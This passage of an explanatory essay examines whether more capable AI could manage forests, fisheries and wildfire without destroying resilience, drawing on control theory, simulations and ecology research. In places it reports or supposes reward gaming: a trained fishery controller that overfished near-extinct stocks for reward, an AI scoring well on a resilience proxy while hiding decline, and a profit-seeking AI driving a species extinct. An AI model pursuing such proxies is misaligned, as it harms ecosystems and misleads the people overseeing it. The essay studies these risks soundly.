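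A smaller competition, the Fire Grand Challenge, gave its top prize to an AI tool that helps communities plan how to reduce fire risk. Vibrant Planet Data Commons developed it with the Kalispel Tribe in Washington state. The competition paired each of its 12 finalists with a local partner and gave each team $50,000 for nine months of field tests, some of which involved controlled burns. These tools may improve decisions about where to burn, but officials still have to approve the burns.

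Faster suppression could help indirectly by saving labour. When the XPRIZE competition began, Lori Moore-Merrell, then the US Fire Administrator, argued that such technologies could relieve firefighters of some emergency work and let them concentrate on prescribed burns and clearing fuel (Axios, *Xprize launches $11-million contest to transform how world fights wildfires*, 2023). This would work if agencies reserved the saved time for those tasks. In 2026 they had too few crews for the fires they were already trying to put out, so they would probably spend the time on emergencies first.

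Suppression drones would also increase the amount of deliberate burning needed. In the example above, using AI against every fire prevents another 32 hectares of mild-weather burning, so crews would have to burn 32 more hectares on purpose each year to make up for it.

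## Would a more capable AI manager escape the pattern?

The AI tools that agencies use against wildfires mostly inform people, who still decide what to do. A more capable AI might take over management of a whole forest or fishery. It could have better information than an agency, control more of the ecosystem, or pursue a wiser aim than a constant yield. Improving one of these can leave the pathology in place or make it worse. For example, drones that put out every fire increase control without changing the aim.

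AI could most obviously help by providing better information. Holling and Meffe's argument applies to systems that are complex, nonlinear and poorly understood, and AI might at least let managers understand them well.

### What a regulator has to know

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby showed that how steady any regulator can keep an outcome is limited by the number of different responses it can make. He called this the law of requisite variety and wrote that "only variety can destroy variety". Suppose a lake has 12 kinds of year, from drought to flood, and its manager can set the dam in 3 ways. At any one setting, each kind of year produces a different water level. A given level can then occur in at most 3 kinds of year, one for each setting, so even the best manager will see at least 4 different levels. Keeping the lake at a single level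 would take at least 12 settings.

AI can add variety to a manager's analysis more easily than to the available actions. An agency that can only send crews or hold them back gains little from a model that distinguishes a thousand kinds of fire season. The law also covers only what it takes to keep a system steady, not whether doing so is wise. A manager with enough variety to keep a forest perfectly constant would have eliminated its natural variation, which is the extreme case of premise 2 in Holling and Meffe's argument.

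Roger Conant and Ashby (1970) went further in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They measured regulation by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the same few outcomes keep recurring. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways, with different results. Always choosing the response whose result is already more common would lower the entropy. The simplest of the best regulators therefore responds to each state in only one way. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

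The theorem proves less than its title suggests. A sluice gate that stays half open counts as a model of the lake if half open is the best setting in every state of the lake. The theorem also does not constrain how a regulator responds to states that never occur, because those states add nothing to the entropy. It does not deal with ecosystems, but it implies that a regulator could be ideal for two centuries of mild fire seasons and respond absurdly to the first extreme one.

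### How far forecasts relax Bode's law

Bode's law applies to a manager who corrects shocks only after they arrive. In *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, Nuno Martins, Munther Dahleh and John Doyle (2007) worked out how much better a manager with advance information can do. For a linear system, their result is

average of log₂ S(ω) ≥ U − C

where S(ω) is the factor by which control multiplies swings of frequency ω, and the average runs over all frequencies. C is the information about coming shocks that reaches the controller, in bits per time step. U is zero if the system is stable without control, and positive if it is not.

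In a stable system with no advance information, the average cannot fall below zero, which is Bode's limit. With one bit of advance information a year, it can fall to −1, so a manager could in principle halve swings of every length. An unstable system uses up some of that information first. This amount, U, is about 0.29 bits for the magnetic levitation device, whose displacements grow by 22 per cent at each step.

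If the shocks follow a bell curve and are independent from year to year, the accuracy of a forecast translates directly into bits.

| Share of the shocks' variance that the forecast explains | Bits a year | Largest possible cut in swings of every length |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 29% |
| 75% | 1 | 50% |
| 94% | 2 | 75% |
| 99% | 3.3 | 90% |

A moderately good forecast therefore helps only a little, but an excellent one could largely free a manager from the trade-off in which reducing variation from year to year leads to larger swings over decades.

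Even perfect forecasts of budworm outbreaks, however, would not stop the forest from maturing.

### Chaos, novel shocks and untested thresholds

Some ecosystems are chaotic, meaning small errors in measuring their present state grow exponentially. Elisa Benincà and colleagues (2008) kept plankton from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory tank under constant conditions for more than six years. The species still fluctuated chaotically, and the researchers could predict their numbers only 15 to 30 days ahead. If errors double every two weeks, counting the plankton ten times as precisely extends the forecast by less than seven weeks. A more capable AI would face the same limit unless the measurements also improved.

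Chaos is a weaker objection than it seems, however, because the sensitivity that magnifies small errors also magnifies small corrections. Robert Desharnais and colleagues (2001) used a mathematical model of flour beetles to find the moments when adding a few adults would calm a chaotic population. Adding beetles at those moments damped the outbreaks, but adding them at other times did not. Slow variables can also remain predictable when fast ones are chaotic. For example, a manager can see that phosphorus is building up in farm soils without being able to forecast next month's plankton.

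Novel shocks are harder to deal with. Galaz, Centeno and colleagues warn in *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021) that AI systems built on historical conditions are likely to fail when ecosystems shift. Forty years of trout catch records from Lake Michigan contained no information about lampreys. An AI with broader knowledge might have done better than one relying on those records, since the lamprey was already spreading through the other Great Lakes, but some shocks have no such precedent.

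Thresholds are also hard to find in advance, although scientists have identified some with differing degrees of certainty, according to *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025). AI could reduce this uncertainty by comparing many similar lakes or by simulating the chemistry of one.

Whether better estimates make a lake safer depends on how the manager uses them. In the model of Lake Mendota, the water stays clear up to a phosphorus load of 1.47 grams per square metre. Suppose a manager estimates this threshold at 1.47 grams, with a typical error of 0.2, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of exceeding it. The manager can then allow a load of about 1.14 grams. If AI reduces the typical error to 0.05, the same risk permits 1.39 grams, and farmers will probably ask to use the difference, much as people build on land that a levee protects. An unforeseen extra load of 0.2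 grams, which would have been harmless before, would then push the lake over the threshold.

### When the better forecaster manages worse

A more accurate model can also lead to worse decisions. In *The Forecast Trap*, Boettiger (2022) simulated a food web in which striped bass and cormorants eat three competing species of herring. The manager wants to protect the cormorants and catch bass and herring, but can count only the bass and the cormorants.

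The manager can choose between two simplified models, both of which treat the herring as a single species. One accurately forecasts the numbers of bass and cormorants, but the fishing policy that looks best under it leads to a steady decline and achieves only 38 per cent of the maximum benefit. The other wrongly leaves out the link between bass and herring and forecasts much less accurately, but the policy that looks best under it achieves almost the maximum.

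A simpler, invented fishery shows how this can happen. Suppose a stock of N thousand tonnes grows by 0.4·N(1 − N/100) thousand tonnes a year. The stock grows fastest at 50 thousand tonnes, so the best policy is to catch whatever exceeds that level each year, which yields 10 thousand tonnes.

- Model A has the growth rate twice as high as it really is. It predicts growth of 20 from a stock of 50, and is wrong every year. But it puts the peak in the right place, so its manager leaves 50 in the sea and catches 10.
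- Model B puts the peak at a stock of 30, with growth of 8.4. Its manager leaves 30 in the sea and catches 8.4. The real stock also grows by 8.4 at that level, so the forecast is right every year.

A manager who compared the two records would choose model B, and would have a smaller catch and a much smaller stock.

Learning from experience can make this worse. In another of Boettiger's simulations, a manager starts out 99 per cent confident in the model that gives the better policy, then shifts confidence towards whichever model forecasts better. This learning reduced the value of the fishery by 58 per cent with two candidate models and by 32 per cent with 42.

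These simulations show that the trap is possible, but not that it is common. A sufficiently capable AI might escape it. In the invented fishery, two years without fishing would raise the stock from 30 to about 48. Model B predicts that the stock would then grow by only about 5 a year, but it would actually grow by 10, so the error would be obvious. However, somebody has to propose this test while every forecast is coming true, and the fleet has to give up two years of catches. In a forest, a similar test could take decades, however quickly an AI can analyse the results.

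### Controllers that learn in simulated ecosystems

Researchers have begun to test AI managers in simulations that include thresholds. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually adjusts its choices to earn more.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) simulated an ecosystem in slowly worsening conditions. A single number represents those conditions, starting at 0.19 and rising as they worsen. Once it passes about 0.215, the ecosystem collapses to a poor state, and the number then has to fall to 0.165 before the ecosystem recovers. The manager earns more when the ecosystem is healthier and can pay to improve conditions, but doubling the effort in one year quadruples the cost.

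The researchers compared the trained controller with a simple rule that exactly cancels each year's deterioration. The rule kept conditions where they started, and random shocks eventually pushed most of the simulated ecosystems over the threshold. The controller spent more at first and moved conditions further from the threshold, and by about the 200th time step it had earned more in total than the rule. When an ecosystem collapsed, the controller usually spent enough to restore it, and abandoned restoration in only 3 of 100 simulations.

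This result counts against the idea that a better optimiser always pushes an ecosystem closer to its threshold. The controller left a safety margin because its reward included the benefits of a healthy ecosystem far into the future. The comparison is a weak test of AI, though, because the simple rule left no margin, and a person who knew about the threshold could have chosen a rule with one.

In *Pretty darn good control*, Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023) set a harder task, with up to three species and two fisheries. They compared a trained controller with two standard policies. One catches the same fraction of the stock every year, and the other catches everything above a fixed stock size. Each simulation ran for 200 years but ended early, with a penalty, if a species fell by about 90 to 95 per cent from its natural level.

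With one species, the controller arrived at a policy of catching everything above a fixed stock size, which is probably close to the best possible. With three species and one fishery, all the policies did about equally well. With two fisheries, the controller clearly did better than the standard policies, even when one species reproduced more and more slowly, a rough stand-in for climate change. Most early collapses involved the predator that eats both fished species. The controller reduced fishing when the predator became scarce, while the standard policies did not account for its numbers.

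This supports the case for better information, because managing each fishery separately left out the species most at risk. But the simulated manager could count every fish exactly, and fleets always followed its instructions. The researchers also varied the growth rates and other parameters to check that the advantage held, but they trained a new controller for each variation, so they did not test a controller whose model of the ecosystem is wrong.

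These controllers were small neural networks, and Montealegre-Mora and colleagues trained theirs in an hour or less on two graphics cards. Today's most capable AI systems could probably find better policies, but if they were trained in the same simulation, they would still learn nothing about a threshold it leaves out.

### Stopping almost every fire

A toy model can illustrate how greater control affects a hazard that accumulates. It is not an estimate for any real forest. Suppose that fuel grows by 1 unit a year up to a limit of 100, and that fires start at random, once every 10 years on average. A fire that nobody stops burns all the fuel and does damage equal to the square of the amount burned. If λ is the yearly rate of fires that escape control, the average damage per year is

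(2/λ)·(1 − e^(−100λ)·(1 + 100λ))

| Fires stopped | Average gap between escaped fires | Average damage per escaped fire | Average damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 200 | 20 |
| 82% | 56 years | 3,300 | 60 |
| 90% | 100 years | 5,300 | 53 |
| 99% | 1,000 years | 9,400 | 9 |

Partly effective fire control gives the worst results. A manager who stops 82 per cent of fires triples the damage, and has to stop almost 98 per cent before control does better than leaving the fires alone. Beyond that point, fires become rarer but can hardly become more destructive, because the fuel has nearly reached its limit. An AI that raised the share of fires stopped from 90 to 99 per cent would cut the average damage by more than four-fifths.

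The harm also takes a long time to appear. If the forest starts with no fuel, then for about the first 50 years a manager who stops 90 per cent of fires has lower expected annual damage than one who stops none. An agency could easily take this as proof that its policy works.

The benefit of near-perfect control depends on the limit. Without the limit, the average damage per year is 2/λ, which rises as control improves, from 20 with no control to 200 if the manager stops 90 per cent of fires and 2,000 if the manager stops 99 per cent. In a real forest, fuel probably does have a limit, because dead wood eventually rots about as fast as it accumulates. But the number of houses at the edge of the forest may keep growing for much longer.

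Partial control does harm only if the damage also rises faster than the fuel. If the damage were proportional to the fuel, with the limit in place, stopping 90 per cent of fires would reduce the damage by 37 per cent.

Near-perfect control must also continue indefinitely. If the manager stopped 99 per cent of fires for a century, the forest would very probably hold the maximum amount of fuel. If control then lapsed because of a budget cut or a software failure, the next fire would probably come within about 10 years and do 10,000 units of damage, the same as 500 years of fires without any control. The model also leaves out the suppression bias, so the 1 per cent of fires that escape may be the most damaging.

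### How much of an ecosystem a manager would have to control

Fire is only one process in a forest, and preventing a shift between stable states may require controlling many. In *Structural controllability and management of cascading regime shifts*, Rocha and Crépin (2025) estimated how many, using 30 diagrams of such shifts in which arrows show which variables affect which others. Feedback loops make the shifts hard to control from outside, so the researchers looked for a set of variables that, if controlled, would break every loop, and added those needed to control the rest of the system.

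In every case, a manager would have to influence some variables inside the feedback loops, such as the number of predators, as well as outside pressures such as fertiliser use. For marine food webs, the manager would have to intervene in about 66 per cent of the variables in the diagram. For the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the figure was at least 40 per cent, and it rose to 49 per cent on average when the researchers linked the collapse to another shift.

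These percentages are a rough guide to difficulty because they depend partly on how much detail scientists put into each diagram. The general point resembles Ashby's law, in that a manager with few levers can't control a system with many independent feedbacks. But some levers are useful in many places. Fertiliser use, sewage, fishing and soil erosion most often needed control across pairs of linked shifts, and governments already know how to reduce all four.

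Rocha and Crépin also simulated networks of up to 100 linked lakes or populations. Their manager knew at the start which places to control, but many of the networks recovered only partly. A likely reason is that the flows of pollution or animals between places changed direction, so the list of places that needed control went out of date. An AI that monitored the network continuously might keep the list current, which would be an advantage over an agency that surveys an ecosystem once and then follows a fixed plan.

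### What to ask for

An AI could have excellent information about an ecosystem and wide control over it, and still wreck it if that served its goal. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that driving a species to extinction can maximise profit. An owner who cares only about profit should kill every whale and invest the proceeds if the whale population grows by at most 5 per cent a year, the last whales cost little to catch, and other investments earn 10 per cent. A more capable AI with the same goal would do this more efficiently.

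The threat of collapse can make an optimiser harvest more aggressively. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) compares two earlier models. Polasky and colleagues (2011) found that if collapse would only make the stock less fertile, the best policy was always more cautious than it would be without the threat. Reed (1988) found that the best policy could be either more cautious or more aggressive if collapse would destroy the stock completely. Any fish left in the sea would be lost in a total collapse, so it can be better to catch more of them beforehand.

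Something like this happened during training in the 2023 fishery simulations. When managing a single species, the controller sometimes fished heavily when the stock was already very low. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues suggest that early in training, when extinction was imminent, catching the remaining fish earned a higher reward. The controller rarely encountered such low stocks later, so further training did not remove this behavior.

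An AI could be told to preserve resilience, but somebody would have to decide which state of which ecosystem it should protect, and against what. Somebody would also have to measure resilience without pushing the ecosystem over a threshold to find out where it is. Indirect measures can reward the wrong behaviour. An AI rewarded for low autocorrelation, for example, could score perfectly by correcting every departure from the average, which would hide a loss of resilience instead of preventing it. An AI rewarded for fast recovery from small shocks would maximise engineering resilience.

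Even a correct measure leaves out things that people value. *The geo-politics of resilience* (Halpern, 2025) traces how planners and companies adopted Holling's ideas and are now automating them, for example with "digital twins", computer models updated with sensor data. Halpern, a historian of computing, points out that focusing on whether a whole system persists can make the loss of individual species from a forest seem acceptable, as long as it remains a forest.

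Halpern also identifies a conflict between this kind of automation and the ecology behind it. Ecologists argue that a system perfectly adapted to the present cannot adapt to change, so systems need diversity and species that seem redundant, but companies usually want software to remove redundancy.

Galaz and colleagues make a similar argument about farming, forestry and fishing. They warn that AI that favours efficiency over redundancy and diversity could speed up the loss of resilience. Automation seems to be most profitable on large farms, which may encourage larger and simpler landscapes. They present this as a risk to investigate, and acknowledge that AI's effect will be hard to separate from the many other causes of land-use change. AI need not have this effect, since the same software could help a farmer manage twenty crops instead of one.

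The people who depend on an ecosystem may still ask for steady output. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024) trained controllers for walleye, a freshwater fish, in the lakes of Alberta, Canada. They tried aiming for the largest total catch, a steady catch, and a catch of large trophy fish. For the steady catch, they raised each year's catch to the power of 0.6 before adding up the years. Catches of 10 and 10 over two years then score 8.0, compared with 6.0 for catches of 0 and 20.

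Knowing the average weight of the fish, as well as the total, helped only when the aim was to catch trophy fish. The researchers did not study the loss of monitoring, but their result suggests one way it could happen. An AI that weighed the cost of each measurement against its aim might recommend dropping a survey that doesn't improve this year's yield, even if the survey tracks a slow variable. Premise 5 of Holling and Meffe's argument could then hold even if no one had become complacent.

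A safer instruction would be to keep the ecosystem well inside its safe operating space. The controller that Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained did something similar when its reward covered the long term. But keeping that safety margin reduces yield every year, so users would have to accept less than the AI could give them, and a government or a court would probably have to enforce the limit.

### An AI that keeps people out

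The landscape architect Bradley Cantrell, the historian Laura Martin and the ecologist Erle Ellis (2017) imagined an AI with a very different aim, which was to counter every form of human influence on a wild place. Their "wildness creator" would control sensors and machines there and work out its own methods, which might include blocking artificial light or removing invasive species. They were not recommending it. The journalist Yong, in *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Cantrell as saying "That's not the direction I want to see us going".

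Part of their purpose was to question how conservationists manage wild places today. Ellis told Yong that even well-meaning people tend to make nature conform to what their culture values. One example is the COTSBot, an Australian underwater robot that recognises crown-of-thorns starfish and kills them by injection to protect coral. The starfish is a native species whose numbers occasionally explode, as the budworm's do. A fleet of these robots might save a lot of coral, but it could also repeat New Brunswick's experience if the outbreaks have a useful role that nobody has noticed. There is no evidence yet that they do.

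The wildness creator would avoid the demand for steady yields, since nobody would harvest anything, but it would still need a definition of wildness. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Designing Autonomy* (2017) asks whether the AI could cull a species that was becoming too common, and contrasts it with a driverless car, which has a clear destination and known rules of the road. Conservationists disagree about whether to favour rare species, common ones or the services that people get from an ecosystem. Galaz and Mouazen also argue in their reply, *‘New Wilderness’ Requires Algorithmic Transparency* (2018), that choosing among these goals is a matter of values.

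Species might also evolve in response to the AI. Heavy fishing has changed the size and age at which some fish mature, and Inhabiting the Anthropocene suggests that organisms could evolve ways to make the AI alter their surroundings for them. Eric Higgs, who studies ecology and philosophy, raised a more practical objection. He told Yong that conservation succeeds only when people are invested in caring for a place, and that the wildness creator conflicts with this.

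### Lost skill and shared mistakes

Successful AI management would also make people dependent on it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to step in when something unusual happens, but without the routine work they lose the practice they need to do so. The Texas ranchers who no longer knew how to treat screwworm wounds were in this position.

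The clearest recent evidence that relying on AI may erode human skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those examined without it afterwards. The doctors and patients were not a randomised sample, so other changes may explain part of the drop, but the drop happened within months. A fire manager may go years between decisions about whether to let a fire burn, and could lose the skill without anyone noticing.

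Farmers and forest users also have local knowledge built up over generations, and Galaz and colleagues note that data-driven systems do not easily capture it. If young people stop learning it because the software is usually right, it will be unavailable when the software fails.

A single widely used AI could also make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose 100 forest districts each have their own manager, who has a 10 per cent chance per decade of letting the forest cross a threshold. A shared AI has only a 2 per cent chance of making a similar error, but the error would affect every district at once. On average, the separate managers lose 10 forests per decade and the AI loses 2. But the managers will almost never lose more than 20 in the same decade, so healthy forests nearby can supply seeds. The AI has a 2 per cent chance of losing all 100.

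Buying AI from several companies may provide less protection than it seems to. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared many language models on multiple-choice tests and found that, in one large set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Managing a forest is different from answering test questions, but models that learn from the same satellite images and scientific literature could easily misjudge the same threshold.

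Connected systems can also fail together for reasons unrelated to their decisions. Galaz and colleagues cite a cyberattack in June 2021 that shut down many meat plants in the United States. An attack on an AI that ran the sluices and pumps of an entire river basin could do much more harm.

Governments could limit these risks by keeping some districts under human management, to preserve the skills and to provide a comparison with the AI. These districts would probably have lower yields than their neighbours in most years, and their residents would question why they were denied the AI.
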